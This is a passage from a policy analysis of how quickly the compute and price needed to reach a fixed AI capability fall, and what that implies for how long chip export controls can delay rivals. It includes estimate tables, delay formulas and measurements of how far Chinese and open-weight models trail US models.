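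For a developer with thousands of chips, a reasonable central estimate is that the computing needed to match a general capability others already have falls about tenfold a year. This fits the longest of Scher's series, the direct estimate in the Rosetta Stone appendix and the critic's forecast. Threefold is a cautious lower figure, since it comes from pretraining alone, and twentyfold is a defensible upper one. These rates are averages over broad tests, so the rate for a particular dangerous skill could be well outside this range.

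| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Annual fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Compute for a given accuracy on images | Up to 2022 | 2.5-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute for a given quality of text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing budgets | Pretraining gains from known changes in method, at each year's typical scale | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
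| Gundlach and colleagues, 10^16 operations | The same gains for a very small model | About a decade | 1.35-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes at 10^19 operations, scored on easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Byrnes | Compute to match GPT-2, from a rough breakdown of costs | 2019–2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Frontier efficiency across 38 benchmarks, without distilled models | Up to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
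| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Improvement in the best methods at each date | Up to 2025 | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| Scher, measured | Catch-up progress, with distilled models | 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) to 60-fold (weighted average) |
| Scher, forecast | Catch-up progress over the following year | 2025–2026 | 20-fold (2 to 200) |
| Cotra and Denain | OpenAI's pretraining loss, with compute unknown | 2022–2026 | No compute estimate; loss fell 7.1 times faster after February 2026 |

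## How fast does the cost of running a given capability fall?

Training is a one-time cost, and anyone who has the finished weights pays only to run the model. Their chips limit how many copies can work at once and how long each can spend on a task.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces a few characters long, and producing one token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. An actor whose chips carry out R useful operations a second can therefore complete R / (2Pn) tasks a second, where P is the number of parameters the model uses and n is the number of tokens each task needs. A server with eight H100s, running a 30-billion-parameter model at a tenth of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, completes about 2,300 tasks a day if each task needs a million tokens. A criminal group could rent one such server. An intelligence service that wanted to complete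 a million of these tasks a day would need more than 400, and an export rule is much more likely to hinder it.

Reasoning models also do better on many tasks the more their users spend on running them (Cottier 2025, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on Epoch AI's research). An actor with plenty of chips can therefore get better results from an older open-weight model by letting it work for longer, while an actor with few chips may never get its model's best results.

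### What the price studies measured

Outsiders rarely know what a developer spends on running a model, so nearly all the evidence comes from prices. Raw token prices are a poor guide because the models differ so much. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026, but input prices in the same data range from one cent to $150. Most researchers instead track the price of the cheapest model that reached a fixed test score at each date, much as the training studies track compute.

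Epoch AI's first study of this kind covered April 2023 to March 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cottier was unsure whether such rates would last.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, got much lower figures by pricing the whole test instead of the token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. A reasoning model with cheap tokens gets no credit under this method if it needs ten times as many of them. They then fitted

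log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

where the logit stretches out scores near 0 and 100 percent, and β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. In that sample the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs. The software figure rests on 13 data points, and its 90 percent interval runs from a price increase to a 32-fold fall. They summarise the results as 5- to 10-fold a year. They suggest that the earlier study came out higher partly because it included the first months of a new market and had far fewer models for each benchmark.

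The longest series so far comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of an Epoch AI report. It tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster in mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly on game-based puzzles, by 7- to 10-fold.

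Individual cases can differ widely from that average. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. Those rounded prices imply a 750-fold fall (Roodman and Bye give 725), or at least 80-fold a year. At the average rate, the price would have fallen 47-fold over the same period, so a forecast based on the average would have been too high by a factor of about 15.

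Part of the explanation is that prices fall fastest when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye find that they fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, and suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. If the rate slows steadily between those two points, a newly reached level of capability becomes about 37 times cheaper in its first year and 9 times cheaper in its second. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar pattern across levels of difficulty, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The average rate probably underestimates how fast prices fall for a capability that has just appeared at the frontier.

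*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a far smaller decline. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale and estimated how the price of a token changed across the whole market at constant capability. The price fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from 10 to 59 percent. Half of the decline came in two months, when cheap new models arrived, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

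The gap between 40 percent and 13-fold arises largely because Zhu's index covers expensive models as well as cheap ones. That suits a price index for an economy, but someone with a harmful purpose needs only the cheapest model that works. Even the lowest prices in Zhu's data, however, fall more slowly than the other studies report. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but says the data cannot test Epoch's result because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. By contrast, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post of August 2026, uses measured costs per task and finds that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

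| Study | What it tracks | Period | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's first study, in Cottier | Price of a fixed test score | 2023–2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value models | Price of a whole test at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | The same, after removing cheaper chips | 2024–2025 | 3-fold |
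| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token across the market at constant capability | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a fixed level | 2025–2026 | About 30-fold |

The lowest cost of reaching a fixed score seems to fall about tenfold a year as a central estimate, and much faster in the first year.

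### How much of the fall reaches an actor short of chips

A price can drop because the model needs fewer operations, because chips have become cheaper, or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. Only the first helps an actor that cannot buy more chips.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate how much of the fall in price comes from better algorithms. They looked at open-weight models, which any hosting company can run, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics benchmarks. After dividing by the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, they were left with a roughly threefold annual fall, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and distillation. Epoch AI has since estimated that chip performance per dollar rose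 by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. That is somewhat more than they assumed, but using it still gives a fall of about threefold a year.

On the mathematics benchmark, prices for all models together fell more than twice as fast as prices for open-weight ones. Shrinking margins may account for much of the difference. Some sellers may also be charging less than it costs them to run the model. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye, objected that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. However, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, which could hold prices up even while each answer takes less computing. That might be one reason Zhu's index went flat in 2026.

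A customer who buys access over the internet gets the full tenfold drop in price for as long as the seller is willing to serve them. But an actor with a fixed stock of chips can run only about three times as many copies each year as the year before, at the same level of capability.

Even a threefold fall depends on someone continuing to publish smaller models that match older, larger ones. A group that stole one model's weights and received nothing afterwards could cut its running costs only by compressing the model or improving the software that runs it. Those costs would presumably fall more slowly, though none of these studies tracks the cost of running a single model over time.

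### The newest models cost more to run

Although the price of any fixed score fell, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the record-holding model through a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. In their example, the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, so the total bill rises tenfold. When they hold spending constant, about half of the measured progress among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond disappears. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run the highest setting of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

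If the cost falls 13-fold a year, a $3,000 task costs about $230 after one year and $18 after two. At $3,000, only governments, companies and a few rich individuals can afford the capability, while at $18 almost anyone can. Cottier estimates that thorough testing for dangerous capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year, because testers have to pay today's price to find out what many people will soon be able to afford.

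Leicht draws the opposite lesson in *Cut Off* for countries that want access to frontier AI. Cheaper access to last year's capabilities does not help a company or defender that needs the best model available, and the best models keep getting more expensive. This supports using chip controls to preserve a lead, but not to deny an actor a fixed capability.

### A year behind on one graphics card

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on four measures: GPQA, MMLU (a general knowledge test), the Artificial Analysis index and LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch concluded that any frontier capability would probably become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

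The evidence for late 2026 is less direct. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the leading closed ones on December 3, so open models in general have not fallen further behind. But that comparison covers models of any size, and the best open-weight ones have often been far too large for a home computer.

Memory is the main obstacle. A top consumer card holds 32 gigabytes. With each parameter compressed to four bits, or half a byte, it can hold at most 64 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the card must also store intermediate results for the text so far. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token, in this case about 37 billion parameters. This reduces the computation per token,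 but all 671 billion parameters must still be in memory, which would take eleven such cards at four bits per parameter.

Mixture-of-experts designs have become more important at the upper end. In Gundlach and colleagues' data for November 2025, they offered the best value among open models at moderate and high prices. Ordinary models, which use all their parameters for every token, stopped improving at an error rate of around 40 percent on GPQA Diamond. If that pattern persists, consumer cards could fall further behind than open models as a group do, unless distillation into small models keeps pace. A lag of about a year is still a reasonable guess for short questions, but it is probably longer for tasks that take hours and fill the memory with intermediate results.

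### Why operations alone do not measure running capacity

The formula at the start of this section assumes the chips reach a tenth of their peak speed. Whether they do depends mostly on memory and the links between chips.

To produce one token, a chip must read every parameter in use from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so with 30 billion parameters in use at one byte each, it can produce about 110 tokens a second for a single user. Its arithmetic units could handle about 33,000, so they are idle nearly all the time. Operators reduce this idle time by batching, which means using each reading of the parameters for many users at once. But each user's text also takes up memory, and the longer the text, the fewer users fit. Models too large for one chip add a further delay, since the chips have to exchange results for every token.

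Agents, models that work through many steps on their own, make all of this worse because their histories are long. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the balance needed between arithmetic, memory speed and memory size varies greatly with the model's design and the kind of work, such as whether it is a chatbot or an agent that operates a computer. In 2026, SemiAnalysis added agentic coding traffic to its public hardware benchmark, which had previously tested chips on single exchanges of fixed length.

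In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index for this reason. The index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by operations per second. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity for 8-bit computing had grown only 2.6-fold, so a count of operations would have missed more than half of the growth.

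Export rules that count only operations also fail to capture differences in memory. The H200, which American firms can now sell to China under licence, performs as many operations per second as the H100. But it has about 1.8 times as much memory and reads it 1.4 times as fast, which makes it noticeably better for running large models. The November 2026 remote-access threshold counts operations and number length but not memory, so two data centres just below it could run quite different numbers of agents for their Chinese customers.

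The supply of chips limits how many AI agents can run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist worldwide, but this is an upper bound and assumes that they run on cheap models. The same chips could run far fewer agents on larger models, so chip controls can still limit how large an operation a government or a large criminal enterprise can run.

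### What a matching test score leaves out

All the rates above treat two models with the same score as equally capable, but often they aren't. A small model may match a large one on science questions because its developer trained it heavily on that kind of question, and do much worse on everything else. Some tests are also faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI published reviews of four benchmarks in October 2026, passing one and judging three flawed. There was too little information to judge four others.

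Leaked test questions affect estimates of price decline more than they affect model rankings. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the order of the models hardly changed, but the estimated price decline shrank by more than half under two of three statistical methods. Some of the apparent gains in cheap recent models had come from memorised answers.

High scores also overstate how well models do real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capability index.

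A cheap model's cost advantage shrinks most on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of its attempts, so it needs about 2.7 attempts per success. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time finishes fewer than 5 percent and needs about 21. If the weaker model costs a tenth as much per attempt, each success costs only about 23 percent less than with the stronger one, although the two models would score almost the same on a short test. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, which narrows the gap in success rates. The calculation also assumes that checking whether an attempt succeeded costs nothing. That is often true for someone trying to break into a computer, who can see whether the attempt worked, but much less often for someone growing a pathogen.

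## How much delay does a chip restriction buy?

A chip restriction leaves its target with less compute, but the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. The delay lasts until the compute the target still has is enough.

Suppose that training a model with some capability takes R operations today, and that this requirement falls r-fold a year. (The section on training called that rate g. From here on, g is the yearly growth of the actor's own compute.) The actor can put B operations into a training run now. After t years the requirement is R/r^t and the actor has B·g^t. The two are equal when

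t = ln(R/B) / ln(r·g)

A control that divides B by k pushes this date back by

ln k / ln(r·g)

years. The table gives the added delay for an actor whose compute does not grow, so that g = 1.

| Annual fall in compute needed (r) | Compute halved | Compute cut tenfold | Compute cut hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 0.4 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
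| 10-fold | 0.3 years | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 16-fold | 0.25 years | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.2 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The threefold rate is the older estimate for pretraining alone, and the sixfold rate comes from Ho and colleagues. The tenfold rate is the central estimate reached above for developers with thousands of chips. The last two rows use the median and the weighted average from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

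Because of the logarithm, officials who want to double the delay have to square the factor by which they cut compute. Rhodium Group estimated that strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in compute in 2027 from six times to twelve. At r = 10, that doubling adds less than four months of delay. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times that of the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. A developer that had to replace its H100s with the same number of H20s would lose about ten months.

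Controls that slow the growth of an actor's compute lower g. Suppose an actor has a hundredth of the compute it needs (R/B = 100) and the requirement falls sixfold a year (r = 6). If its compute triples every year, it reaches the capability after 1.6 years. If a control holds that growth to 1.5-fold a year, it takes 2.1 years. Even if its compute stops growing altogether, it takes only 2.6 years, because the requirement keeps falling.

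The added delay does not depend on R, so a control delays a modest capability as long as an advanced one, provided the target could not already reach either. If a control cuts an actor's largest possible training run from 10^27 operations to 10^26, the actor can still use more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, according to Kaplan. If it knew Anthropic's methods, it could still match those models without delay. backslashN (2026) similarly concluded in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that where international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters, the unmonitored ones may soon have enough compute to be dangerous, or may already have it.

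The formula also assumes that r is the same at every scale. Since new methods save less compute in small training runs, the formula probably understates the delay from a very deep cut. If r were 10 for the first tenfold cut and 3 for the second, a hundredfold cut would cause a delay of 3.1 years, compared with 2 years if r stayed at 10.

### A lasting gap and a temporary denial

Relative to the leader, the same tenfold cut can last indefinitely. If the leader and the rival use equally good methods and their compute grows at the same rate, both benefit equally from every improvement and the ratio between them stays at ten. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this point about companies: a trick that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged.

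The capability scale from the Rosetta Stone paper lets us roughly convert that ratio into time. Using the same methods, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up about 0.39 points lower on the scale. The best models gain about 0.55 points a year, so the rival is about eight months behind. As long as the ratio holds, the rival still reaches every level about eight months after the leader.

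The control achieves the goal of keeping American models ahead for as long as it lasts, but it gives officials who want to keep the rival from ever having a model that can, say, break into power grids only eight more months before the rival has one.

If the leader's compute grows faster than the rival's, the ratio between them may rise from ten to twenty or fifty. The rival still reaches older capabilities on the same dates, unless the leader's spending takes chips or researchers that the rival would have used.

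### Does the lead itself shrink?

Some researchers argue that even the relative aim will fail in the end, because extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. The best-known version is by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a leader that increases its spending on compute 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model it trains. Both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold). Their measure is pretraining loss, the error in predicting text, which falls with effective compute C roughly as

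L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Compute cannot remove the 1.7, since some of what people write is unpredictable. It reduces only the first term, which both developers are driving towards zero. The leader gets close to zero sooner and then has almost nothing left to gain, so the meek developer narrows the gap.

By these equations, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20, a little over three years after both started from the same budget. It falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The timing depends heavily on the scaling law's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years using an older estimate, in which compute reduces loss more slowly.

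A chip control is more like limiting a rival to a constant fraction of the leader's compute than to a fixed budget of $1,000, but the same equation applies. A rival with a tenth of the leader's effective compute always has 43 percent more avoidable loss than the leader, but the absolute difference falls by 30 percent each time both multiply their compute by ten. On this measure, the lead shrinks toward zero even though the control has not weakened.

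People who only run models should catch up faster. A user whose inference costs fall tenfold can afford a model ten times larger, which under the usual scaling rules has been trained with about a hundred times as much compute. Eventually the user can afford the largest model available and has fully caught up.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, had moved much closer to the overall best by 2025. Among models of a fixed size, a crude stand-in for training compute, the gap to the overall best looked constant or perhaps growing. That gap was largest in the 2023 and 2024 data, whereas the forecast peak was around 2027.

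The most useful reply comes from the same group. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that convergence depends on how performance is measured. The paper proves that any measure with an upper limit must converge, because both developers approach that limit. A measure without a limit converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, and almost no measure of practical interest grows that slowly.

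One measure of capability can have an upper limit while a closely related one does not. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and a model fails each step with probability ε. Its chance of finishing a task of fixed length cannot exceed 100 percent, so weaker models catch up. The longest task it can finish half the time is about 0.69/ε steps, which grows without limit as ε falls. A model that fails one step in a hundred can manage about 69 steps, and one that fails one in a thousand about 690. Fogelson and colleagues apply this to real trends and find that the gap in task length keeps growing, while the gap in success rates on four-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks widens and then closes.

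In chess, engines keep getting stronger with more compute, and the stronger engine still beats the weaker one. But any cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat a human doesn't need the best engine.

On this view, compute controls can sustain a lead in capabilities where more is always better, such as the number of targets an attacker can handle or how quickly it adapts to a defender. Controls only delay harm that depends mostly on a model crossing a threshold, such as being able to reliably guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Fogelson and colleagues add that gaps usually widen before they close, so officials could see a lead grow for years in an area where capabilities later converge.

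The original paper also acknowledges weaknesses in using loss as a measure. A tiny improvement in average loss can hide a large gain in a skill such as arithmetic, which few sentences in the training data require. The paper's model describes systems that imitate human text, and it leaves open whether the same model holds for reinforcement learning, where systems can acquire skills that the text does not contain. That doubt has become more serious since the paper was written, because so much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. The convergence argument is therefore a poor basis for predicting that America's overall lead will vanish, but the case that chip controls cannot keep dangerous capabilities out of reach permanently does not depend on it.

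### If scarce chips also slow research

A restriction may lower r as well as B, because researchers need compute to test new methods. The table assumes that the restriction doesn't affect r, so the actual delay may be longer than the table shows, possibly much longer.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. It estimates from the original papers how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine, whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they were faster ways to carry out the same mathematics.

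Barnett then found that researchers could still have made about half of these discoveries if no project had been allowed more compute than GPT-2 took to train, or more than eight H100s. He concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for it.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether a method works in large models. The list also excludes post-training and anything closed laboratories have kept secret. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount required grew 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that by 2028 a typical innovation of this kind could need 10^24 operations and around 1,000 H100s. Large Chinese companies would still have that much compute, but they could run far fewer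 such experiments at once than their American competitors.

Counting innovations also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the Transformer. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) sorts methods by whether they help at every scale or only at large scale. Josephson's team added three methods that help at every scale to a small version of GPT-2 and cut the compute it needed about 3.5-fold. He estimates that methods that help only at large scale, mainly the Transformer and its derivatives, have brought gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to run. It seemed to offer little when researchers tried it on small models in 2019, but became important as models grew. Josephson expects hardware controls to slow the discovery of such methods without stopping progress.

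The Transformer fits both accounts. Its benefit grew enormously with scale, as Josephson says, but eight modest chips were enough to discover it. Finding out how far it would scale was the expensive part. A developer under export controls can often skip that part, because the leading developers have already done this work and their products show that the method works.

Epoch AI examined how far such shortcuts can take a laboratory with a tenth of its competitors' compute. It doubts that poorer laboratories invent better methods faster, since richer ones can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Copying helps them more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, perhaps a tenth as many as o1,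 though the figure for o1 is a guess. But rich laboratories also copy ideas from poor ones, and a laboratory that copies still needs months to train its own model.

Distillation is the one shortcut that clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, and by more for narrow ones. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. However, distilled models lose ability as they get smaller. On the science test GPQA, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI expects the shortcuts together to narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

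In the formula, a threefold saving from distillation reduces a tenfold cut to an effective cut of about 3.3-fold. At r = 6, a rate that excludes distilled models, this shortens the delay from 1.3 years to 0.7. The rates of 16 and 60 already include distilled models, so applying the saving to them would count it twice.

The opposite extreme is a laboratory that can copy nothing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models progress in which compute for experiments is the only input to better methods. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to that of compute, so a developer whose compute grows half as fast also improves its methods half as fast.

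Under this rule, slowing the actor's compute growth in the earlier example from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year lowers r from 6 to about 1.9 and pushes arrival from 1.6 to 4.3 years. The delay is now 2.7 years instead of half a year. A one-time tenfold cut in compute would delay the same actor by about 2.1 years, the time its compute takes to grow back tenfold, compared with 0.8 years if its methods kept improving at the old pace.

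Whitfill and colleagues built the model to forecast time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. The researchers used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. This slowdown moved their forecast for a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. When the system had to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay was seven years. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that time horizons rose with training compute at a fairly steady rate. But they compared only two families, and the check provides little evidence about where better algorithms come from.

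The modelled slowdown has not begun, so the forecast is still untested, but progress has been much faster than even its faster projection. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, rather than the seven months the forecast assumed, and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. At that pace, a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) would arrive before the end of 2027.

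One possible reason is that AI systems now do part of the research, which the model deliberately leaves out. Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) believes that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI doubling the pace of progress compared with the fastest earlier rate. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a laboratory short of chips would have fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments, and the control would lower its r by more than it does now.

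*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate of this effect at the frontier. It proposes that AI companies limit research on new capabilities to 15 percent of their compute, and estimates that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In its example, a company without a cap uses 64 percent of its compute for that research, so the cap would cut this to about a quarter. The estimate applies to the leading companies, which have nobody to copy.

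Followers may find copying harder too. Anthropic let outside evaluators see internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Such secrecy lowers r for followers, however many chips they have.

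Most real targets lie between the two extremes. China's leading developers publish good research, read other developers' work and distil from American models. A tenfold cut probably delays them by about a year. A developer that had to rely on its own experiments might lose two years or more, so secrecy and limits on distillation matter about as much as the chip restriction.

### A forecast from 2024

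The most detailed projection of these delays in a policy report predates most of the evidence. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, assumes that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months and that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. Together, these rates cut the cost of training a given capability by a factor of about 730 over five years, which Scharre rounded to 1,000.

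He also modelled perfectly enforced controls that denied an actor any chip better than those of 2020. This actor would pay four times as much as an unrestricted one to train a frontier model in 2024, and about ten times as much by 2027. It would soon be unable to afford to train frontier models, but it would still reach any given level of capability only two to three years late, because better methods would keep reducing the compute needed. The delay formula gives a result in that range, 2.3 years for a tenfold increase in cost at his rate of algorithmic progress (2.7-fold a year).

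He forecast that the price of a model equivalent to GPT-4 would fall from $50 million in 2022 to $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. For the restricted actor, he forecast $7 million in 2024. RAND notes that in December 2024 DeepSeek reported training a model of that level for $5.6 million. That is below the restricted forecast for 2024 and somewhat above the unrestricted one. The unrestricted forecast is the fairer comparison because DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which matched the H100's computing performance and which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

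By 2026, training costs appear to have fallen faster than Scharre forecast. Magic spent roughly $500,000 on a run that matched the pretraining of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a far stronger model than GPT-4. That is only twice what Scharre had projected for a model at GPT-4's level. Magic's figure leaves out post-training, but V4 Pro is so much better than GPT-4 that a GPT-4 equivalent almost certainly costs less than he expected.

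Scharre overestimated the size of frontier models. He projected that training them would take 1.8 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and 2.6 × 10^27 in 2027, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than his 2024 figure. At least at Anthropic, better methods contributed more to progress than he expected, and larger training runs contributed less. Faster improvement in methods weakens a strategy of denial. If requirements fall tenfold a year instead of 2.7-fold, the tenfold penalty he described for 2027 delays its target by one year instead of two or three.

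The restricted actor he describes has never existed, either. Besides the H800s, DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 A100s that it bought before the controls began. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made at least several hundred thousand AI chip dies for Huawei in breach of the rules. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run large models, in December 2024, but reports of the plan had appeared in July, so Chinese buyers had five months to stockpile it. Researchers at RAND argue from this that the controls were slow and leaky, and that they need time to take effect as older chips fall behind. They are right that DeepSeek's success doesn't prove controls useless, but it does mean that the k in the formula was much closer to 1 than to 10 while Chinese laboratories were catching up with GPT-4.

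## How far behind are developers with fewer chips?

On general tests, the best Chinese and open-weight models of 2026 have been roughly four to nine months behind the best American models. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, though Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed. Estimates vary partly because the lag differs from test to test and partly because analysts define it differently.

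### How analysts measure the lag

The most careful measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the regularly updated version of the Rosetta Stone scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as caught up if it beats the older model in 5 percent of statistical resamplings of the data. If the open-weight model must actually score higher, the lag is six months.

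The same data can also give a lag of about seven months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI found separately that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that these results differ because developers release models only every few weeks or months, so there is rarely an older model with the same score. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). An analyst can therefore choose to report a lag of more than eight months, counting from GPT-5's release, or five months, counting from Gemini 3 Pro's. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the US and Chinese scores and measure the distance between them.

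Epoch AI reports that Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged behind the leading models on the index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every leading model in that period was American.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Arena scores, which come from people voting for the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 1,503 points to 1,464. Stanford expresses this as a lead of 2.7 percent and concludes that the gap has effectively closed. The percentage means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is close, but many votes concern everyday questions that both models answer well.

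Bloomberg Intelligence also measures the gap as a percentage, and put Chinese models 6 percent behind US models in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise.

| Measure | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, lenient test | Open-weight behind closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
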